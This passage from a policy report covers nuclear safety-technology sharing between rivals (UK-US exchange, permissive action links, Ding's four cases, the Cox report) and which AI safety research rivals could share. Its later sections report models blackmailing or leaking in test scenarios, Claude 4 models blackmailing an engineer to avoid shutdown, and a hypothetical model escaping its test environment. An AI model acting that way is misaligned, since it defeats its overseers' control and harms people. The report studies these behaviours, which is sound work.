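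The exchange also improved safety, although nobody had designed it to do so, because British reviewers with different safety rules found faults that the American designers had missed or accepted. Britain adopted the American Mark 28 warhead, which was lighter and used much less nuclear material than its own. A British bomb with the new warhead cost about £500,000, compared with £1.2 million for the earlier model. But British safety officials would not approve the American design until engineers altered it. Eric Younson, who handled the British side of the exchange in Washington, later recalled that a British study of the warhead for the American Polaris missile found a significant chance that it would go off too early under water.

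### Britain's success, Soviet pressure or lobbying?

Britain's own achievements, the explanation the law itself suggests, were clearly necessary but do not fully explain why sharing was restored. Congress would not have shared weapon designs without them, but Britain had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and got only the limited agreement of 1955. Two weeks before Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test, Eisenhower had already promised to change the law. American designers were surprised in August 1958 by how much the British knew, so an accurate idea of British skill cannot have been their government's reason for making the 1958 agreement. At most, it acted on a general belief that Britain had become a serious nuclear power, which the tests of May and June 1957 had encouraged even though they were not fully successful.

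The Soviet threat fits the timing much better. Strauss was in London five days after the launch of Sputnik, and within three weeks the president had promised to change a law that had blocked him since 1953. Soviet success also weakened the main objection to sharing, the fear of leaks, because the Soviets now seemed to need fewer American secrets. But the threat doesn't explain why only Britain got weapon designs, since the Soviet Union threatened all of America's allies.

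Lobbying had failed repeatedly since Attlee's cables of 1946, so it cannot explain why the law changed in 1958. It probably explains why the governments moved so quickly once the law could change. By then an informal group of scientists, officers, officials and intelligence staff in both countries wanted more cooperation, and many of the scientists had known each other at Los Alamos. William Penney, who led the British weapons laboratory, often dined with old Manhattan Project colleagues on his visits to America and learned a good deal from them. After 1958 the same group picked the subjects that presidents then approved for exchange. The evidence for its influence before 1958 is thinner, because Americans who helped the British risked prosecution and wrote little down. Much of that evidence comes from British participants' recollections decades later.

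The Soviet threat therefore seems to best explain when sharing resumed, and Britain's progress seems to best explain why Britain alone got so much. Eisenhower's own views also mattered, because a president who agreed with the Joint Committee could have responded to Sputnik by spending more on American weapons without sharing anything with Britain.

### Working groups and renewals

The two countries soon replaced general meetings with joint working groups, each on a subject such as explosives, electronics or the handling of plutonium. They also exchanged visits and reports on narrower topics and held "stocktakes" every six months to review progress. Later groups discussed weapon accidents, nuclear terrorism and waste. An office in the Pentagon passed secret papers to a British office in Washington, which sent them on to London.

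In May 1959 the governments amended the agreement so they could trade nuclear materials and the non-nuclear parts of weapons. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the power of nuclear weapons. From 1962 Britain also tested its weapons underground in Nevada.

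The agreement was permanent, but *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) finds that cooperation has fluctuated since 1958. American presidents still had to approve new subjects, and Frank Panton, a British official who took part, confirmed that they approved none between 1965 and about 1971. The working groups either stopped talking or kept to what earlier presidents had allowed. The United States could therefore reduce the exchange to very little without breaking the agreement or announcing a decision.

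The renewals that attracted attention every ten years covered the transfer of materials and equipment, since the provisions on exchanging information had no expiry date. Butler (2004), in *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement*, reported that President Bush was extending the transfer provisions to the end of 2014 despite growing controversy over the agreement's legality. A further amendment extended them to 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation*.

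On 25 July 2024 the governments signed an amendment that removed the agreement's expiry date by deleting the words "prior to December 31, 2024" (IPFM, *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement*, 2024; UK government, *UK USA Amendment Agreement Atomic Energy Mutual Defense Purposes*, 2024). Transfers of naval propulsion technology would also become reciprocal, according to President Biden's letter to Congress (White House, *House Document 118-156*, 2024), whereas in 1958 the reactor had gone only from the United States to Britain. The amendment took effect on 14 November 2024, so every part of the agreement now continues indefinitely.

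## When have states shared safety technology with adversaries?

While Britain was struggling to maintain its atomic exchange with the Americans, it agreed to exchange technical information with the Soviet Union. The two countries had been allies since Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, but neither trusted the other much. According to Coldspur's *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, an essay on a history website, they signed the agreement in September 1942, apparently without Roosevelt's knowledge. It consisted of diplomatic notes about "war-like weapons", and the UK Parliament's *Exchange of Notes [with the Soviet Union] regarding Exchange of Information* lists these notes as unpublished.

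The notes formalized a policy that British ministers had already announced. In July 1942 Sir Andrew Duncan, the Minister of Supply, told the House of Commons that both governments wanted their military missions to collaborate closely on "the design and performance of all forms of war equipment". When an MP asked whether the Soviet mission had told Britain anything about dive-bombers, Duncan would not say (Hansard, 1942). British learned societies had already met at the Royal Society that March to coordinate their own exchange with Soviet institutions, according to Hansard.

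Britain's most valuable contribution to the Soviets was probably intelligence about the German army, some of it from decoded German messages. Churchill feared that the Germans would learn of the codebreaking through a Soviet leak, so he let the Soviets have the decoded material only in heavily processed form. The Soviets gave Britain much less technical information in return. The Americans, who shipped the Soviet Union nearly 4.8 million tons of cargo in 1943, also had trouble getting information back. They wanted to know how their equipment performed in battle, but the Soviets would not tell them freely, according to *British-American Plans and Soviet Expectations*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history.

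The Soviets were especially unwilling to let foreigners observe their military firsthand. When the Americans offered to send heavy bombers to the Caucasus during the battle of Stalingrad, the Soviets wanted the aircraft but not the crews. In January 1943 Stalin rejected an American survey of Siberian airfields, telling Roosevelt that only Russian inspectors could inspect Russian military sites.

In the spring of 1943, some American officers proposed a clause in the next supply agreement that would give American attachés in the Soviet Union the same access that Soviet attachés had in the United States. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, advised against it because keeping the Soviet Union in the war mattered more. The White House had also forbidden using supplies as a bargaining tool. The British services argued over whether to insist on reciprocity too. By October 1945, the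 British general just back from Moscow had "no doubt whatsoever" that Britain should keep insisting on it, according to the War Office's *Relations with the Russians* (1945).

Generosity had worked for Tizard in 1940, but it failed with the Soviets for several reasons. Unlike Tizard's American hosts, the Soviets kept their visitors at a distance. They also had less reason to trade, because their agents in Britain were already supplying the atomic secrets they most wanted. The long delay in opening a second front in France soured dealings on every subject. The British and Americans also kept the atomic bomb out of the exchange. The exchange agreement seems to be the one that Roosevelt misunderstood when he restricted atomic sharing with Britain in December 1942.

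Historians disagree about how bad relations were. Alaric Searle's *Uneasy Intelligence Collaboration, Genuine Ill Will, with an Admixture of Ideology* emphasizes the ill will surrounding the British mission, but others have found that a large and important flow of intelligence survived it. They may be describing different kinds of information. The position of a German division helps an ally for a few weeks at most, but a weapon design keeps its value after the war, when the ally may have become an enemy.

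### Ding's four cases

Safety technology ought to be easier to share than weapons, because an accidental nuclear explosion in one country could endanger everyone else. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, set out to explain why the United States has nevertheless shared it with some nuclear powers and withheld it from others. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared four cases, using archives and 20 interviews:

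- The United States shared the basic idea of the permissive action link (PAL) with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963.
- It withheld complex safety and security devices from China between 1990 and 1999.
- It also withheld them from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003.
- It shared complex warhead security technology with Russia between 1994 and 2007.

The obvious explanations are political and military. Leaders do not want to be seen helping an adversary, and safety advice might improve its weapons. Ding thinks the complexity of the device also matters. A government can share a simple device with little contact, but a complex one requires engineers on both sides to work together closely enough to pass on tacit knowledge. They also need to know each other well enough to do this without giving away secrets or suspecting a trick. If they do not already have that relationship when the need arises,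 their governments may be unable to cooperate even if they want to. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson for AI from the PAL.

### A lock simple enough for a speech

The United States developed the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock for nuclear weapons, out of concern about its own weapons. At the end of 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, and saw allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs. In some places, only a young American sentry with a rifle stood between a foreign pilot and the bomb. Agnew and engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, argued for a coded lock. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe.

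American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have permissive action links too, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. A journal published the speech the following year, so Soviet officials could read it.

The Soviets needed only to hear that the Americans were using permissive action links (PALs), and why, because the first PALs were simple. A nuclear weapon explodes only after electrical signals have armed and fired it. An early PAL was roughly a switch in the circuit carrying those signals, and it stayed open until someone entered a short code. Engineers who could build a hydrogen bomb could design such a switch themselves. They learned nothing from the disclosure about how American warheads worked, and it did not make Soviet missiles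 more accurate or powerful.

It is hard to tell what good the American speech did, because Soviet leaders already kept tight political control over their warheads and had their own reasons to want locks. They might have developed locks at the same time without it. The case suggests that a state can share a simple safety idea without giving up much, but it is weaker evidence that sharing changes what a rival does.

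A thief with time and tools might get around a switch near the outside of a weapon, so designers of later PALs buried the lock deep inside, where nobody could reach it without taking the warhead apart. They also made the lock disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

A warhead's lock has to suit that warhead's design. To help a foreign colleague build one, an American engineer would need to know how the foreign warhead fires, which is among any government's most closely guarded secrets. Explaining the American lock would reveal something about American warheads and perhaps how to defeat their locks. Much of the skill is in knowing how these locks fail, which engineers learn from years of tests and could hardly convey in an article.

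### Negative guidance

The United States partly got around this problem with France. From the early 1970s, American scientists advised French weapon designers, although American law did not let them hand over designs. The French described their plans, and the Americans told them whether those plans seemed sound. This became known as negative guidance, because the most useful answer was often a warning that an approach would not work.

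The method protects the adviser's documents better than the knowledge in them. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one possibility out of 1,024, and an engineer who learns that an approach won't work may save a year of tests. The method also makes the asker reveal more than the adviser, since the French had to describe their own designs first. France could accept this because the United States was still an ally after France left NATO's military command in 1966, but China or Pakistan would have had to describe their warheads to an adversary.

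The American help to France also went beyond safety to warheads and missiles, partly because the Americans wanted the French force to be better. The French case is therefore a precedent for using negative guidance, but it is not evidence that negative guidance keeps safety advice separate from weapons advice. Whether it does depends on which questions the adviser agrees to answer.

### Russia: first a measurement, then a warhead

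American and Soviet weapon scientists first worked together on a large scale in 1988. A treaty their governments signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, mainly because the two sides disagreed about how to measure an explosion. For the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists went to Nevada in August to measure an American test, and in September Americans measured a Soviet test near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

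The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and how fast the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. Instruments that close to a bomb might also record something about its design, so the scientists had to agree in detail on what each side could measure. They did, and the two countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

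The experiment was about verification and made no weapon safer, but weapon designers in both countries got to know one another through it. In 1992, soon after the Soviet Union broke up, Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, visited its Russian counterpart for the first time. Russian nuclear scientists were short of money and demoralised, and the Americans feared that someone would steal or sell bomb materials. The laboratories began working together directly, first on basic science and then on guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

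In December 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange unclassified information on the safety and security of nuclear warheads. One resulting project was TOBOS, a system that monitored warheads so that those responsible for them would know if something was wrong. The Russians built it with American help.

This division of labour addressed a fear that any recipient would have. A government that installs a foreign device on its warheads has to worry that the device could reveal their location or let the supplier disable them. The supplier's assurances can't settle the question, because a supplier with bad intentions would give the same ones. The Russians built TOBOS themselves, so they knew what was in it, and the Americans could help them without seeing inside a Russian warhead.

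Ding treats the Russian case as the main evidence that former adversaries can share complex technology when their engineers already know each other. The timeline is consistent with this, since the scientists had been meeting for six years before the 1994 agreement and had begun with work that required less trust.

### Pakistan: help that stopped outside the warhead

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government worried that extremists might get hold of a Pakistani weapon, so it gave Pakistan equipment and guard training to protect its nuclear sites. It did not provide advanced locks for the weapons.

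Pakistani officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden switch that let the United States turn off their weapons. They had reason to be suspicious, because the United States had spent years trying to stop their programme and had imposed sanctions after the tests. Few weapon scientists from the two countries had worked together, so nobody in Pakistan could vouch for the Americans from experience. Pakistani officials later said they had developed their own coded controls.

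The law was another obstacle. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear members to help non-nuclear states make nuclear weapons, and it counts a country as nuclear only if it tested a weapon before 1967. Pakistan is therefore a non-nuclear state under the treaty, despite its arsenal. A lawyer could argue that a lock does not help anyone make a bomb, but this is harder to argue when the lock is part of the warhead. A purely legal explanation fits the Pakistani case almost as well as Ding's does.

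### China: an exchange that ended before it reached weapons safety

Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the exchange with China, gives the fullest account of the Chinese case. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces the exchange to Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with close ties to the Chinese weapons programme. Yang visited Los Alamos with a scientific delegation in 1978, and four years later he arranged for Agnew to see Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site. Agnew had left Los Alamos by then and went as a private citizen.

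The Chinese asked Agnew to take a request for help with PALs back to Washington. The Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew, who had helped to bring the PAL into being, thought this very short-sighted. The legal argument was weaker than it would be for Pakistan, because China had tested its first bomb in 1964 and so was not covered by the treaty's ban on helping non-nuclear states to make weapons. The United States had also published the basic idea twenty years earlier and had almost nothing to lose by explaining it again.

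Each side used the contacts to learn about the other. In 1990 five Americans visited Lop Nur and other Chinese weapons sites. Only two were full-fledged Los Alamos weapon scientists; the other three were associated with American intelligence. The Chinese knew this but still gave them what Hecker calls extraordinary access. When a Chinese group asked in 1994 to see the Nevada test site in return, the Department of Energy refused.

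Hecker went to China twice that year. He and his colleagues concluded that the Chinese had built their warheads mainly to be reliable and depended on strict procedures to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if a weapon's ordinary explosive goes off by accident at a single point. They also seemed to lack insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. The Chinese hosts said they were interested in working on weapons safety.

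Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust, and get to weapons safety later. Most of Washington worried about espionage and possible Chinese links to Pakistan's and North Korea's missile and nuclear programmes. The State Department confined the first projects to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials, and officials from six government bodies supervised the work. As a result, Hecker writes, Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapon scientists. Joint projects began in 1997. The most important was a week-long demonstration of how to guard and track nuclear material, held at a civilian institute in Beijing in late June 1998.

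### The Cox report

In 1998 the U.S. House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to find out whether American companies had given China missile technology when they used Chinese rockets to launch satellites. In October the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with documents showing that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles.

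The committee delivered its classified report in January 1999. It concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons. It also alleged that China was using the laboratory exchange to gather intelligence (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*). In March the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that the laboratory had dismissed a scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, although Hecker considers his security violations egregious.

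Scholars at Stanford University found that the committee had some important facts wrong and had drawn some unwarranted conclusions. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the head of the CIA, agreed with the committee that China had obtained secret warhead information by espionage. It also agreed that this had probably sped up China's weapons development, though more by informing Chinese designs than by letting China copy American ones. The panel recommended a separate study of scientific contacts with China because those contacts might have value for safety and non-proliferation.

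The formal programme is an unlikely source of the leak because the two countries' steering groups were only beginning to meet in 1995, when the informant handed over the documents. The first workshops took place a year later. The visits since 1978 are harder to rule out, but nobody has proved that any secret passed through them.

Even so, the exchange ended before the scientists had done any joint work on weapons safety. The Chinese government broke off all contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories, and American agencies and members of Congress also discouraged contact.

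The United States and China tried to resume cooperation in 2004. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the American official responsible for the laboratories, could get Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Qian would not give way because the Cox report had hurt him personally. Many people in China had believed the report, and even relatives and friends of the country's weapon scientists thought the scientists had stolen their achievements. Two successive presidents favoured resuming the cooperation, but neither government would compromise on the letter's wording.

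### What did China learn?

Hecker argues that the exchange was right and that ending it was a mistake. The evidence in his account is more mixed than that.

He thinks that Chinese scientists were more interested in how the Americans organised a weapons laboratory, including how they trained people, tied experiments to computer codes and checked those codes, than in particular secrets. A country can use such knowledge for generations, long after specific information has gone out of date. China later rebuilt its own weapons complex on broadly American lines, with large experimental machines, powerful computers and a graduate school. If he is right, the visits may have helped Chinese weapons research without any breach of security, and a search for stolen documents would not have revealed it.

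Hu Side, a former director of the main Chinese weapons laboratory, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear materials and related matters. He said the laboratory was much more interested in basic science, because its main job was to keep China's weapons reliable without testing them. Working with the Americans would let China improve its science more cheaply. The Americans considered basic science the harmless part of the programme and a way to build trust, but it was the part most useful to Chinese weapons work.

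China did most of its rebuilding after 1999, when the American exchange was over. It could draw on published American research and on scientists who had trained in the West and returned, and it also had Russian help. Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories have worked together since the early 1990s, mostly on science relevant to weapons and with little apparent attention to safety or security. Ending the American exchange deprived the United States of one of its few sources of information about the Chinese weapons programme without cutting China off from foreign knowledge.

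China also made its warheads safer on its own. It claimed to have demonstrated insensitive explosives in its last nuclear test, in July 1996. Better safety was one of the reasons Chinese scientists gave for wanting more tests before China signed the test ban treaty. But the same series of tests led to smaller and lighter warheads. A test in October 1994, which happened without the Americans' knowledge while Hu was entertaining Hecker's group at the laboratory, demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads that would eventually let China put several on one missile.

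Cooperation with civilian institutes lasted longer. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities. In 2016 China and the United States opened a nuclear security training centre outside the city. Hecker believes the Chinese weapons sites benefited indirectly because China's civilian experts passed on what they had learned, though he concedes the Americans cannot be sure how much the weapons sites adopted.

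From 2014 to 2020, a group at Stanford limited what it gave away in another way. Brandt and Hecker, who both took part, describe workshops in which Chinese and American experts studied how terrorists might attack with radioactive material and what a defence would have to do. The experts mostly didn't discuss the equipment itself, because the organisers reasoned that China could by then build whatever it needed and that it was more useful to discuss what the equipment should be for. This largely avoided the problem of technology transfer, but it would not have worked with a country that lacked the engineers.

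The pandemic interrupted the workshops in 2020. Official cooperation on nuclear security has also stopped, and NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, blames strategic competition. In July 2026, NTI met Chinese experts for two days of unofficial talks at the training centre that the two governments had opened ten years earlier.

### How far can four cases go?

Ding's four cases are very few for testing a theory, especially since they differ in many ways. Only one involves a simple device, and only one involves engineers with a long record of working together. If the Russian case has another explanation, there is little other evidence that contact between engineers determines whether states share safety technology.

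Russia after 1991 was hardly a rival. It was poor and in turmoil, it needed American money, and both governments feared losing track of Russian warheads. Pakistan and China had no comparable reason to let Americans near their weapons. The Joint Verification Experiment is better evidence about rivals because the Soviet Union still existed in 1988, though relations were already improving fast. But in that experiment the two sides shared a method for measuring explosions, which was far less sensitive than a device attached to a warhead.

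Contact between engineers is also partly a result of political trust. American and Russian scientists got to know each other because their governments let them. American and Chinese scientists were eager too, but the State Department restricted them to a few subjects, and then the Cox report ended even those exchanges. The 1982 refusal also fits Ding's theory badly, because the simplest kind of PAL would have required no relationship at all. Officials turned the Chinese down on legal grounds and seem not to have considered offering the basic version.

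A weaker version of Ding's claim survives these objections. Political will may be enough to share a simple device, but sharing a complex one also requires engineers who already know each other, and governments cannot build those relationships in a crisis. The best evidence is the Pakistani case. After September 2001, the United States badly wanted Pakistan's weapons to be secure, but Pakistan would not have trusted any American help with the inside of the warhead.

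Even successful sharing might do harm if it makes a government more willing to take risks with its weapons. PALs made it easier for the United States to keep nuclear bombs on allied aircraft in Europe, since the locks reduced the reliance on sentries. At the time of the American offers, observers believed that Pakistan stored its warheads in pieces, away from its missiles, which would have made them slow to use in a war but very safe in peacetime. With a lock that its generals trusted, Pakistan might have kept complete weapons ready for use.

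The strength of this objection depends on what the country would do without the help. If it is going to put its weapons on alert anyway, a lock can only make them safer. Withholding the technology did not keep China cautious. In the 1990s, China had a small force and relied on strict procedures. Hecker now describes a force of perhaps 600 warheads that China is making larger, more varied and quicker to use, and the Americans did not help make those warheads safer.

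## Which AI safety research could be shared without transferring capabilities?

The Soviet Union could use the idea of a coded lock without learning how an American warhead worked. Bucknall and colleagues looked for AI safety research that rivals could share on similar terms, and considered four risks:

- Cooperation might advance the frontier, meaning the abilities of the strongest AI systems anywhere. A government that wants to be the only one to gain from an advance would object to this, and so would one that thinks nobody should make the advance yet.
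- It might advance the rival in particular, through the results or through the people and equipment the rival gets to work with.
- It might expose other secrets. Two countries that study how AI could attack computer networks, for example, may have to tell each other about the weak points in their own.
- It might give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both countries will use.

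They then rated four areas of research against these risks. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Protocols are agreed definitions and procedures. Infrastructure is the computers and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Enables harm |
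|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

Protocols got the lowest ratings because they mostly contain what everyone involved already knows. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident without disclosing any. The main danger is political, since countries and companies sometimes push for standards that suit themselves.

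Verification did nearly as well, because checking a claim usually reveals less than an open-ended investigation. If a developer says that it trained a model on a certain set of data, a verifier only has to confirm or refute that. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But inspectors who count the chips in a data centre might also see how its owners guard it, and a country that helps to design the checking system could build in a way to cheat. To address the risk of cheating, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying people who find flaws.

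Sharing infrastructure is riskier because computers that run safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Sharing some kinds of software avoids most of the risk. For example, a country can share a general toolkit for testing models, such as the British government's Inspect, without revealing anything about its own computer systems.

Evaluations are closer to capabilities research than they seem. Testers who want to find the limit of a model's abilities look for ways to get better answers from it. One way is to tell the model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks so much that some reasoning models now have it in their standing instructions. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons require specialist knowledge that governments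 prefer not to share.

These ratings are informed judgements with no measurements behind them. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that their list of risks is complete, and they did not study how much cooperation in each area would help. Their four areas also leave out methods for training a model to behave well, which many people would think of first as AI safety research. Safety and capability are hardest to separate in these methods, but they mention human feedback training only as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance.

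*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where both competitors could benefit. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for this, so it suggests that scientists from several countries accept their view but is not independent evidence for it.

### How closely are safety and capability connected?

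Some earlier writing was more optimistic. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, described performance and safety research as "two different research streams". If that were true, rivals could coordinate on safety research and keep their performance research to themselves.

*Safetywashing* tested the idea in 2024 on 26 chat models. It combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models' results. It then ranked the models by this score and by their results on various safety benchmarks, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the two rankings were identical, zero would mean that they were unrelated, and a negative figure would mean that more capable models tended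 to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
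| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, American students' scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, which test much the same thing, have a correlation of about 82 percent. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA largely measured general ability. Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem, and the researchers found it hard to predict which ones from a description. Even two measures of the same property, whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, could differ. One common measure had a 96 percent correlation with accuracy itself, and another had 20 percent.

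These figures compare different models, so they don't directly measure the risk of transferring capabilities. A government deciding what to share needs to know what a method does to one model. For example, the biosecurity figure is strongly negative because better models know more biology, and the benchmark counts dangerous knowledge against them. But a method for removing that knowledge would give a rival no new abilities, so it might be one of the better things to share.

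The correlations are more useful for deciding what is worth sharing. If a safety property improves whenever models get more capable, a rival's next model will probably have more of it anyway. *Safetywashing* advises researchers to focus on problems that will remain as models grow, and the same advice would suit an exchange between governments.

Later measurements suggest the connection is less uniform. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 benchmarks for their main analysis. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The findings held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

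A test of bias can end up measuring reasoning. In one item from a popular benchmark, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on this benchmark were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish when they release a model.

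Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that whether a safety test tracks general capability can depend on how it is scored. They had models read records of AI agents' actions and judge whether the actions were unsafe. Models with more general knowledge were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect), but they were barely better at recognizing harmless records as harmless (0.16). The researchers also tested whether models would resort to blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more capable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of about −0.45. The correlation shrank to −0.16 among 40 models, so a result from a couple of dozen models is not a safe basis for a decision about exports.

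Other tests find almost no connection. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful tools, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for capability but 0.09 lower for avoiding harm.

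These results are mildly encouraging for sharing. If capable models are often no safer than weaker ones, something other than capability must account for much of the difference in safety, and researchers may be able to improve safety without improving capability. To find out whether a particular method does this, they would have to test a model's safety and abilities before and after applying it.

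Officials would still need to decide how much added capability to accept as a side effect. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) suggests that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. This principle is sensible, but safety and capability have no common unit, and Wang and colleagues' results show that such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of measure. A 2 percent gain could also matter a great deal if it were all in weapons design.

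### Five things a government might share

Bucknall and colleagues rated whole research areas, but a government would have to decide about particular documents and devices. The ratings below are this report's own, except those in the last row, which Bucknall and colleagues gave to verification as a whole.

| Item | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Enables harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
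| A brief incident report | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| A shared test protocol | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Full results of a biological-weapons evaluation | Minimal | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| A training method that reduces misbehaviour | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Minimal | Minimal/moderate |
| A way to verify computing use | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |

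In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

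Suppose a model in an American laboratory escapes its test environment through a flaw in widely used server software. A useful warning could take two sentences, naming the software and advising the Chinese to check their own systems. It would reveal that an American model could find and use such a flaw, and for a few days the Chinese could exploit the flaw against anyone who had not repaired it. But it would not reveal how to build the model. A full technical account, with the model's reasoning and a description of its training, would be much riskier and would probably not help the Chinese protect themselves any faster.

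The two governments also plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A testing protocol that only lists what to test for and how many times to run each test could be as harmless as Bucknall and colleagues' ratings suggest. A protocol that includes the best known ways to get a model to show dangerous abilities is more sensitive. Sheehan thinks sharing approaches to testing could be one of the most valuable results of talks with China, but he concedes that there is sometimes "a fine line" between testing for an ability and building it. If the details seem too risky, he suggests the two sides discuss general approaches instead.

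Rivals could also share tests but keep the results private. *MAD problem*, an article on American and Chinese AI policy, describes such a scheme, in which both countries would use common measures of dangerous behaviour. It also quotes Jeffrey Ding's warning that data for monitoring safety is hard to tell apart from information that matters for development, a difficulty his nuclear cases also suggest. Withholding results avoids much of that problem, but neither country would know whether the other's models had passed.

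A shared test can also mislead people. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass them, whether or not it means to deceive anyone, and the model may be no safer in other situations. The table therefore rates the protocol above minimal for enabling harm.

The results of a biological-weapons evaluation are the hardest of the five items to share. Full results would include the questions, the model's answers and an expert's opinion of which answers would really work. The expert's corrections might be more dangerous than anything the model wrote. A rival could also infer from the results roughly how good the model was in general, because this kind of knowledge rises closely with overall ability. China's government has plenty of biologists and would not need an American model's help to learn how to make a pathogen, so the greater danger is that the results would leak to a group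 without such experts. The United States could avoid most of these risks by telling China only that models above a certain level of ability had begun to give real help to untrained people. China could then test its own models without seeing any of the biology.

### A method that is already public

The training method is the most interesting case because it improves a model's conduct directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down.

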